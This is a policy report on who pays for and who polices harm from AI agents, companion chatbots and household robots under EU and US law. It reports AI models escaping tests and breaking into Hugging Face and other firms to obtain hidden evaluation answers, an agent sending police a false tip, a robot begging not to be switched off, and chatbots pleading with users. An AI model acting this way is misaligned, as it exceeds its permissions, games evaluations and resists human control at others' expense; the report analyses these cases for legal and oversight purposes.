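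That reassurance disappears if someone other than the user turns off the emotional mode. A daughter might do this because she thinks her father has become too attached to his robot, and he would wake up to find it behaving differently. In such cases, the standard could let the robot's warmth fade over several weeks, while still allowing the user to turn the mode off immediately. The planned rules on deleting data may cause a similar loss even if nobody changes the mode, since a robot that must erase old conversations may lose what its owner has told it about his late wife.

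The robot should also not object to being turned off. Aike Horstmann and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, had a small humanoid beg some participants not to turn it off. Of the 43 who heard this, 13 left it on, and the others took about twice as long to turn it off as people who heard no objection. The participants had met the robot only minutes earlier. Someone who has lived with one for a year might find it harder to turn off, so a laboratory that tests only whether the switch works would miss the main way a robot could defeat it, which is to talk the user out of using it.

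The ministry plans separate standards for mechanical safety and ethics, so a robot that gently keeps hold of a person's hand after they say goodbye could pass both. A tester could check for this by timing how long the robot takes to let go.

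## Who pays when an agent, chatbot or robot causes harm

A person harmed by an AI agent, chatbot or robot can normally get compensation only by relying on a contract, proving that somebody was careless or showing that a product was defective. These claims can be brought against different defendants and cover different losses.

Suppose a household robot receives a new AI model overnight. The next morning it steps backwards while carrying laundry and knocks over a visitor, who breaks a wrist. The robot's maker bought the model from another company, an installer mapped the home and set the robot's speed, and the owner switched it on. The visitor loses €9,000 in medical costs and earnings. The fall also destroys a €300 pair of glasses and a €1,500 laptop that the visitor uses only for work.

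### Contracts and the law of agency

The owner can demand a repair under the purchase contract, but the visitor has no contract with anyone. Contracts matter more for software agents because customers have usually agreed to the supplier's terms. If an agent deletes records that cost a firm €400,000 to rebuild, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees of €12,000, the firm bears the other €388,000 unless a court sets the limit aside. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the customer.

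The word "agent" is misleading when applied to software. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. The agent owes the principal loyalty, and others can sue the agent for wrongs. Software cannot legally agree to anything and has no assets to pay damages. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, therefore treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it.

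A company can sometimes be held to what its software tells customers. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had flown. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$812.

A company is harder to hold responsible when its software does something that nobody authorised. An employer is usually liable for wrongs that employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful. But that rule applies only when an employee has committed a wrong, and in law software cannot commit one. Noam Kolt, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, argues that the usual ways of monitoring and disciplining agents fail when software works faster than any human could. Kolt would divide responsibility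 among developers, deployers and users according to how well each can prevent and remedy harm. The principle is sensible, but a court would still have to work out who could have prevented the harm, which is also the difficult part of a negligence claim.

### Proving fault when nobody chose the act

To win a negligence claim, the visitor must prove that a defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. With AI, there may be no person acting carelessly when the harm occurs.

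In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They "were not instructed to target Hugging Face", according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes an Anthropic research agent that tried to complete US visa applications and sent police a false tip about a murder.

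A claimant in such a case has to look for fault in earlier decisions, such as how the company isolated its models. OpenAI says it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. According to a Reuters report cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), the company also took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the breach. These facts might support a negligence claim, but there is no settled standard for how securely a company must contain an agent. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic considers liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

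American courts sometimes decide whether a precaution was reasonable by comparing its cost with the harm it would have prevented. Suppose the robot's maker has 10,000 robots in homes, and the update gives each a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an injury that costs €50,000. The expected harm is

10,000 × 0.001 × €50,000 = €500,000.

If a €200,000 test would have prevented €400,000 of that harm (80%), skipping the test looks careless. But to show this, the visitor would need figures that only the maker could have, and the maker may never have collected them.

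A visitor who proves carelessness could still lose on causation. Suppose instead that a reasonable maker would have tested the update on 1,000 tasks, this maker tested it on none, and the error occurs once in 10,000 tasks. The tests would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of revealing the error, so the visitor would probably have been hurt anyway.

The other defendants are harder to sue. The model's developer can say it never saw this robot or this hallway. The installer is at fault only if it did its own work badly, for example by setting the speed too high, and the owner is at fault only for something like ignoring a warning. Gardhouse and colleagues call this division of responsibility the "many-hands problem". All four may have behaved reasonably, even though their decisions together produced a dangerous robot.

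### What the EU's new product liability law changes

Under product liability, a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The EU's 1985 directive left it unclear whether software on its own counted as a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, expressly includes software. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so the 1985 rules still govern a robot sold a month earlier.

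A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to learn after sale when they decide this. A manufacturer, including a robot's maker, can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

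The Directive also makes a defect easier to prove. If the visitor presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and the robot's recordings, subject to protection for trade secrets. Courts must then presume certain facts unless the defendant disproves them:

- The product was defective if the defendant withholds evidence, the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm, or an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
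- The defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
- Either or both of these are true if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point in dispute is likely.

If a robot reverses into a visitor, who falls and breaks a wrist, the maker might dispute even a seemingly obvious malfunction by arguing that the visitor stepped into the robot's path too late for any robot to stop. A court would then have to examine the recordings. If it finds the robot defective, causation is easy to show, since a broken wrist is a typical result of being knocked over.

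| Possible defendant | In negligence | Under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Liable if it tested or released the update carelessly | Liable without fault if the robot was defective |
| Model developer | Liable if it trained, tested or described the model carelessly | Also liable if a defect in the model made the robot defective, unless the robot's design or the maker's instructions were to blame |
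| Installer | Liable if it chose unsafe settings or gave poor instructions | Usually not liable unless it substantially modified the robot outside the maker's control |
| Owner | Liable if they ignored a warning or misused the robot | Not liable |

If the maker and the model developer are both liable, the visitor can generally claim the full amount from either, and the two companies then divide the cost between them. The maker owes the same amount even if the owner left toys on the floor, but it might owe less if the visitor was careless.

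The maker's best defence may be that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the maker controlled the product. This defence fits an unexpected failure of a learned model, but it fails if the defect was discoverable, even if looking for it would have been too expensive. It probably does not cover an error that a longer test would have revealed.

### Losses the Directive leaves out

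The visitor can recover the €9,000 and the price of the glasses and, depending on national law, may also be compensated for pain. The laptop is excluded because the visitor used it only for work. The owner cannot use the Directive to claim for damage to the robot itself. The old rules would also have excluded the glasses, because they cost less than the €500 threshold for property damage. The new law abolishes that threshold, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

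These exclusions matter most for software agents, because the Directive helps least with the kinds of harm that office agents seem most likely to cause. Only natural persons can claim, and they cannot claim for purely financial losses. If an agent buys the wrong shares or pays a supplier twice, its maker owes nothing under the Directive. According to ActuIA, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries even if it was not at fault, but not for lost money. The Directive covers destroyed data such as family photographs, but not a firm's customer records.

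For companion chatbots, the important addition is "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Diagnosed depression could qualify, but dependence without an illness probably would not. In the earlier example, a chatbot's pleas when users said goodnight caused 50 of 300 cases of depression. If a court regarded the pleas as a defect and depression as the typical result of that defect, it could presume that the pleas caused any one of the 300 cases. But the company could rebut the presumption with its own data, which would show a five-in-six chance that the user in question would have become depressed anyway.

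### What went missing with the AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The proposal covered claims based on fault rather than product defects. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Once a claimant had established a defendant's fault, a court could also have presumed that the fault led to the AI's harmful output, if that was reasonably likely. National law would have determined which losses counted, so the proposal could have helped claimants whom the Product Liability Directive does not cover, such as a business that lost money or a job applicant whom an employer's AI agent unlawfully rejected.

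The withdrawal took away help with proving a claim, not an existing right to compensation. The political debate has sometimes blurred this distinction. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued in the European Parliament in October 2026 that AI companies should be liable in the same way as the maker of a phone charger that explodes. The new Directive already largely provides this for people injured by faulty AI products.

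Van Sparrentak makes a stronger case that a new liability act should cover testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and Hugging Face could not claim under the Directive anyway because it is a company. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in an interview that several members of parliament see such incidents as evidence of gaps in the law (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

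Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen has likewise said that the Act is enough to address risks from autonomous agents, according to Jahangir. This is a weak answer on compensation, because the Act lets authorities fine companies but provides no money for the people those companies harm.

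### Which countries have adopted the new rules

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which the 27 member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more had draft laws, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

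Germany has since joined them, bringing the total to at least four. Its new law applies from 9 December (Hesse 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but its parliament had received no government bill by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

If a country is late in writing a directive into national law, victims there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. The country's courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and victims can sometimes sue the state for the delay. In early 2027, two people with the same injury from the same model of robot could therefore have quite different claims in Berlin and Vienna.

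Some differences between national laws may last. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to deny makers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, as the Directive permits. Finland and Sweden also plan to help claimants who face less than "excessive difficulties" in proving their case. Courts may have to decide whether that help is lawful, since the Directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or weaker than its own.

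### American lawsuits over chatbots

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and the main test cases concern chatbots. Families usually bring claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence together, according to Baker McKenzie. They can do so without a companion chatbot statute, although some states' statutes add a right to sue.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI app, in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to one of the app's chatbots and died by suicide. She alleged that the app's design was dangerous for children. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company's founders.

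In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. The companies argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, but Conway was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech. She also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged supplier of a component, which is the model developer's position in the robot example. Google said it had not created, designed or managed the app.

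Lawyers often cite the ruling for more than it decided. At that stage, a judge has to assume that the allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death. Other courts do not have to follow her. Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*. The settlement is not a finding of liability, and it meant that no jury examined the evidence and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

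The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Public Knowledge notes that their legal claims are nearly identical to Garcia's. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says that he had been suicidal long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he broke OpenAI's terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

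OpenAI points to his earlier suicidal thoughts, which bear on causation, but a company can still be liable for making an existing danger worse. Its argument about misuse depends partly on whether it should have expected teenagers to get around its safeguards. It probably should have, since so many of them use the product. The referrals to help are some evidence of care, though a jury could ask why the conversations continued after so many warnings.

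More families have sued since. According to Axios, a father alleges that Google's Gemini encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life. Google replied that Gemini had referred the user to a crisis hotline several times and that AI models "are not perfect". Another suit alleges that ChatGPT reinforced delusions that led to a murder-suicide. If that claim succeeds, companies may owe compensation to people who never used their chatbots, just as a robot's maker may owe it to a visitor the robot injures.

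State attorneys general have also sued. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in January 2026 for allegedly failing to protect minors. An attorney general can usually bring a consumer protection case without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest thing to prove in the families' cases. But the penalties generally go to the state rather than to the families.

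Companies changed their products while these cases were pending. Public Knowledge reports that OpenAI made ChatGPT more restrictive after Raine's death and that Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations for users under 18 in November 2025.

### Section 230 and chatbot output

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service is not legally the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This is the main reason people generally cannot sue a social network over another user's post. Courts have also applied Section 230 to claims about a platform's design when the real complaint was about users' content.

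It is unsettled whether Section 230 protects chatbot companies. A company loses the protection for content that it helped to create or develop, and a chatbot's sentences come from the company's own model. Public Knowledge therefore thinks Section 230 does not cover generative AI, but acknowledges that others disagree. Opponents of this view can argue that a model recombines other people's text in response to a user's request. Character.AI could add that its users design many of its characters.

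The protection probably depends on what the chatbot did. A company has a good argument for it when its chatbot reproduces a web page word for word, but a poor one when the chatbot writes its own plea for the user to stay. The Garcia ruling dealt with product liability and the First Amendment, so it does not settle the question.

Even without Section 230, separating design from content is difficult for chatbots. A missing age check is clearly a design choice. A tendency to agree with delusions also comes from design, but users encounter it only as words. The problem hardly arises when the household robot knocks someone over, because the injury comes from a physical action rather than from words.

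### When the defendant runs out of money

People who win a lawsuit may not receive full compensation if the defendant cannot pay. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) cites "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had debts of more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. The lawsuits against the company may have contributed to the bankruptcy, but they were not necessarily the main cause.

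A bankruptcy filing generally pauses private lawsuits against the company. In December a buyer won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The two sums together are only slightly more than the reported minimum debt. Bankruptcy costs and any secured lenders are normally paid first, so families whose claims are still undecided may receive little.

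American bankruptcy courts can also often approve the sale of a business free of many earlier claims. A new owner could therefore keep running the chatbots without owing anything for past injuries.

### Proposals for deciding who pays

Strict liability would make a company pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. This avoids the problem of finding fault when nobody chose the harmful act. Kahn compares the company to the owner of a tiger, who in many places is responsible for anyone the tiger hurts. Porcaro argues that American courts could apply an existing form of strict liability by treating advanced AI as an "ultrahazardous" activity.

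However, American courts usually reserve this rule for uncommon activities, such as blasting, that carry a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care. The rule is therefore a poor fit for an assistant that people use every day. It is better suited to testing a model with reduced safeguards, although a break-in that exposes data may not count as physical harm.

California has taken a much smaller step. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The robot's maker could no longer argue that the robot acted on its own, but after the Air Canada case, probably few courts would have accepted that argument.

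The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI. As Public Knowledge describes the bill, a developer would have to prove that it had used a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. The developer would also have to warn of foreseeable risks, which the bill presumes are not obvious to anyone under 18. Deployers would be liable only if they substantially modified the system without authorisation or intentionally misused it.

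Requiring developers to justify their designs would help families who cannot see a company's internal tests. Public Knowledge objects that this would also expose small open-source developers to claims over uses they cannot control, while a company as rich as OpenAI could treat the occasional lawsuit as a nuisance. The EU's Directive suggests an answer by exempting open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, while keeping companies that build such software into their own products liable for those products' defects.

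Another approach is to name the responsible party before anything goes wrong. In the UK, an authorised self-driving entity answers to the regulator for how a car drives itself, and the person in the driving seat is then immune from most driving offences. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the car's insurer compensate the victim first. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The insurer can limit its liability if the owner altered the software without permission or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety.

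Under a similar law for robots, the visitor would claim from one insurer without having to find out who trained the model. But household robots lack the registration and compulsory insurance that make this workable for cars. A legislature could begin with robots heavy enough to injure someone by falling on them.

Lawmakers could also adopt compulsory insurance on its own, as the European Parliament recommended in 2020 for high-risk AI. It would protect victims when a company goes bankrupt. If 100,000 robots caused ten serious injuries a year, at an average cost of €200,000 each, claims would total €2 million a year, or €20 per robot before the insurer's expenses. With 100 injuries, the figure would be €200 per robot. Nobody yet has the data to know which estimate is closer.

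Insurers also rely on accidents being mostly independent, as car crashes are. One faulty update could make all 100,000 robots dangerous at once. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A compulsory scheme might therefore need a limit on each insurer's losses and a fund to cover the rest.

### Whether heavy liability deters useful products

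Companies may withdraw useful products if they have to pay for every injury. Suppose a care robot prevents 100 falls and causes ten. Its users are better off, but the company pays for injuries from the ten falls and gets nothing directly for the 100 the robot prevented. The company can charge more for a robot that prevents falls, but the people who need one most may not be able to afford it.

There is evidence that liability risk can reduce innovation. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied American suppliers of the plastics used in medical implants. The suppliers' liability risk rose sharply around 1990, and innovation in implants fell substantially afterwards. The suppliers earned little from implants compared with what a lawsuit could cost them, so some stopped selling to implant makers.

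A developer of general-purpose AI models could make the same calculation about care robots or toys. Kahn adds that liable AI companies might also move into their customers' businesses, presumably to control how people use their models. Both possibilities are reasons to make the company that sells the finished product pay first, and to hold the model's developer liable only for defects in the model.

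They are not good reasons for light liability in general. If a company cannot sell a chatbot at a price that covers the cost of the injuries it causes, the chatbot may do more harm than good. Low liability also lets a careless company undercut one that pays for proper testing.

This reply holds only if courts can identify those injuries, which is plausible for a broken wrist but much less so for a suicide. A jury could blame a chatbot for a death that would have happened anyway, or reject a valid claim because the family could not prove causation. The United States faced a similar problem with childhood vaccines in the 1980s, when lawsuits drove several makers out of the market. Congress created a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates people for certain injuries without proof of fault. A levy on companion robots or chatbots could finance a similar fund, but the rate should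 be higher for companies whose products cause more injuries. Otherwise, companies would have less reason to prevent injuries.

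## Detecting failures and enforcing the rules

Victims can sue and regulators can impose fines only after somebody realises that an AI system caused harm. The company that would have to pay is often the only one with the records to prove it. The EU, California and New York therefore require some developers to report serious failures, but their rules don't cover most of the everyday harm that agents, companion chatbots and robots might cause.

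### From a hidden error to a recall

Suppose the office agent that ranks 300 job applicants for a manufacturer rejects 90 of the 150 women and 75 of the 150 men. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve even if the agent treated both groups alike, so the manager has little reason to suspect bias. If the same pattern appeared at 100 firms, the agent's provider could rule out chance, but it would need those firms to share their results.

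The deadlines for reporting a serious incident start only once someone notices it. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider of a high-risk system must report the incident to the national market surveillance authority, which polices product safety, as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which may include a recall, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. An order could therefore follow within about three weeks of discovery, but discovery may take months.

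The provider must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts software updates as such changes. The notice requirement protects the evidence without delaying urgent repairs much, since the provider does not need the authorities' permission. However, Gardhouse and colleagues find no specific requirement that the provider report its investigation's conclusions.

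The Commission's draft lists a recruitment system that excludes people by gender as an example of a reportable failure, but only where the interference with rights is significant and on a large scale. Bias affecting the manufacturer's 300 applicants may not meet the test of scale, though bias across 100 firms probably would. The duty to report may therefore depend on pooled data that nobody has collected.

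The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. But the rules classifying listed uses as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the duty probably won't bind providers of recruitment agents before then.

### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, and the voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for meeting it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also focus on the most advanced models.

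| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, models with systemic risk | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of the system | Developer of the model | Developer of a frontier model | Frontier developer with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| To whom | National authority or AI Office | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | State financial services department |
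| Usual deadline | 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Shorter deadline | 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None |
| In effect | Mostly from December 2027 | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

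New York's deadline is the strictest, but what counts as an incident matters more than how fast a company must report it. California covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage
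- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's final law follows California's approach closely.

A business agent that deletes records worth €400,000 would probably not trigger any of these duties. Keeping records is not a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, and the loss is far below California's threshold. A biased recruitment agent might trigger the EU's duty for high-risk systems, but the American laws do not cover discrimination.

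A companion chatbot that contributes to one user's depression comes closer to the EU's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's draft guidance counts a psychological disease as serious harm if it impairs everyday functioning. But companion chatbots are not generally high-risk, so their providers need not report under Article 73. If the chatbot ran on a model with systemic risk, the model's developer might have to report the case under Article 55, but only if it learned of the illness and could link it to the model. That duty would not apply to a small app on a less capable model. California's law would not cover the case either, because a chatbot that pleads with a user is not out of its developer's control. Some companion chatbot statutes require annual reports, but these count crisis referrals and would not identify this user.

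If a household robot breaks a visitor's wrist, the injury counts as serious harm under the draft's standard, which includes temporary impairment of a body function. Article 73 would still not apply, because the Digital Omnibus moved machinery out of most of the EU AI Act. But EU product safety law generally requires makers of consumer products to report accidents that seriously harm someone's health, and an American maker may have to report the defect to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. If the robot hurt an employee badly enough to require a hospital stay, an American employer would have 24 hours to tell the workplace safety agency. These reports record that a robot injured someone, but not necessarily that a new model caused the injury.

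Gardhouse and colleagues credit California and New York with basing legal duties on the developer instead of a product's intended purpose, but warn that the laws may miss capable agents from smaller companies. California also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold that a very capable model could fall below if it was trained efficiently.

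### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, two of OpenAI's models, including its flagship, Sol, had entered Hugging Face's working systems to get the hidden answers to their own evaluation. Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue had guessed from the attack's sophistication that a leading AI laboratory was involved. A short reporting deadline would have made little difference at first, because OpenAI did not yet know that its models were responsible.

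Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had entered three outside organisations' systems during tests, and later added a fourth case. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company explains it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what it wanted, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering assessment, but the investigation was its own.

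Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". OpenAI did file a serious-incident report under the EU AI Act, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required one. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

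The doubt is understandable, because the Act defines serious incidents to cover death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A break-in at a software company does not clearly qualify unless it damages property or exposes personal data. The Code of Practice explicitly mentions serious cybersecurity breaches, but not every developer has signed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have, while Gardhouse and colleagues describe Meta as a prominent holdout.

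California's law probably would not have required a report either. Nobody was reported hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and a model that breaks into another company has not necessarily deceived its developer.

### The European Commission's response

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, days after OpenAI's disclosure. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information.

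Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the first such requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

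On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Opening an investigation would not mean the Commission had found a breach. If it did find one, it could fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could also require the company to change a model or withdraw it from the market.

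The United States has no federal regulator with comparable powers over these models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded to the Hugging Face break-in with an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to slow or shut down any model that cost at least $100 million to train. This ability would help only after the developer had noticed that something was wrong.

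### The research exemption

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape a test. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover the break-ins.

The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", according to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data on it. The agent's accidental escape from a simulation into another company's servers fits that definition poorly.

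Pistillo (2025) makes what may be a better argument, based on timing, in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*: a company can put a system into service by using it internally, and the exclusion covers only the period before that. On this reading, a company could not rely on the exclusion for a model its staff already used every day, even if the public had never seen it. The argument's weakness is that the Act refers to a provider's "own use in the Union", and much of the internal use takes place in California. A model already on sale in the EU at the time of the test would avoid this difficulty.

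Article 2(6) also exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo compares this exemption with EU chemicals law, which treats small-scale laboratory work under controlled conditions differently from research aimed at products. A commercial flagship model would fail the "solely" requirement, and a test that reached another company's systems was not well controlled. Pistillo admits being uncertain how far the comparison holds, since some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. Pistillo wrote the memorandum before the break-ins and works for Apollo Research, which has since become one of OpenAI's outside assessors.

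The Commission may not need to regulate the tests themselves. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout a model's life, which Pistillo notes includes development before release. If a company sells such a model in the EU, the Commission can ask why the company's risk assessment did not prevent a test from reaching the internet. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources expect an argument of this kind. This seems to be the Commission's most promising route, though it would be harder to apply to a test of an entirely new model.

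Exempting research makes sense because a failure inside a laboratory normally hurts nobody outside it. That reason no longer applies when containment fails. Parliament and the Council could clarify the law by stating that the exclusion ends once a test affects anyone outside the laboratory.

### National authorities and the AI Office

National authorities supervise most AI systems, and the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as the European Commission's *Article 75* page explains. The exceptions include AI in regulated products such as machinery, AI in critical infrastructure, and some systems that banks, police and border authorities provide.

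If OpenAI sold the manufacturer an agent built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI and a national authority would supervise the manufacturer. If a software company built the agent on OpenAI's model, the national authority would supervise both the software company and the manufacturer, and the AI Office would supervise only the model. The same split would apply to a companion app. National authorities would supervise a household robot even if its maker had trained the model.

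Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this division could delay intervention. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. An agent that makes 1,200 tool calls every working day would make about 100,000 in four months. If a national investigation stalls because the authority cannot get information about a model, the AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. Both periods are maximums. The Omnibus put one body in charge when a single company makes both the model and the agent, but the problem remains for agents that combine several companies' products.

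The article also criticises how much the Act relies on companies to regulate themselves. Companies classify their own systems, mostly check their own compliance, and choose which safety measures are "appropriate" under the Code. The article cites a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. That figure comes from March 2023, before the Act was final and the Commission had drafted its classification guidelines, so it probably overstates the current uncertainty. The criticism of the Code is harder to dismiss, because the Code lists safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify them, but doesn't require developers to adopt any.

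The AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 200 people to implement the Act, including 100 in the AI safety unit. By July 2026 the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web. Those 36 have to cover all four systemic risks that the Code singles out, for every major developer. Gardhouse and colleagues counted about 30 staff at METR, a non-profit that mainly evaluates the risks from agents.

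Pay is part of the problem. The table gives annual base pay for senior technical roles, as Gardhouse and colleagues report it.

| Employer | Base pay (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 126,000–175,000 |
| METR | 200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | 241,000–422,000, with some roles above 724,000 |

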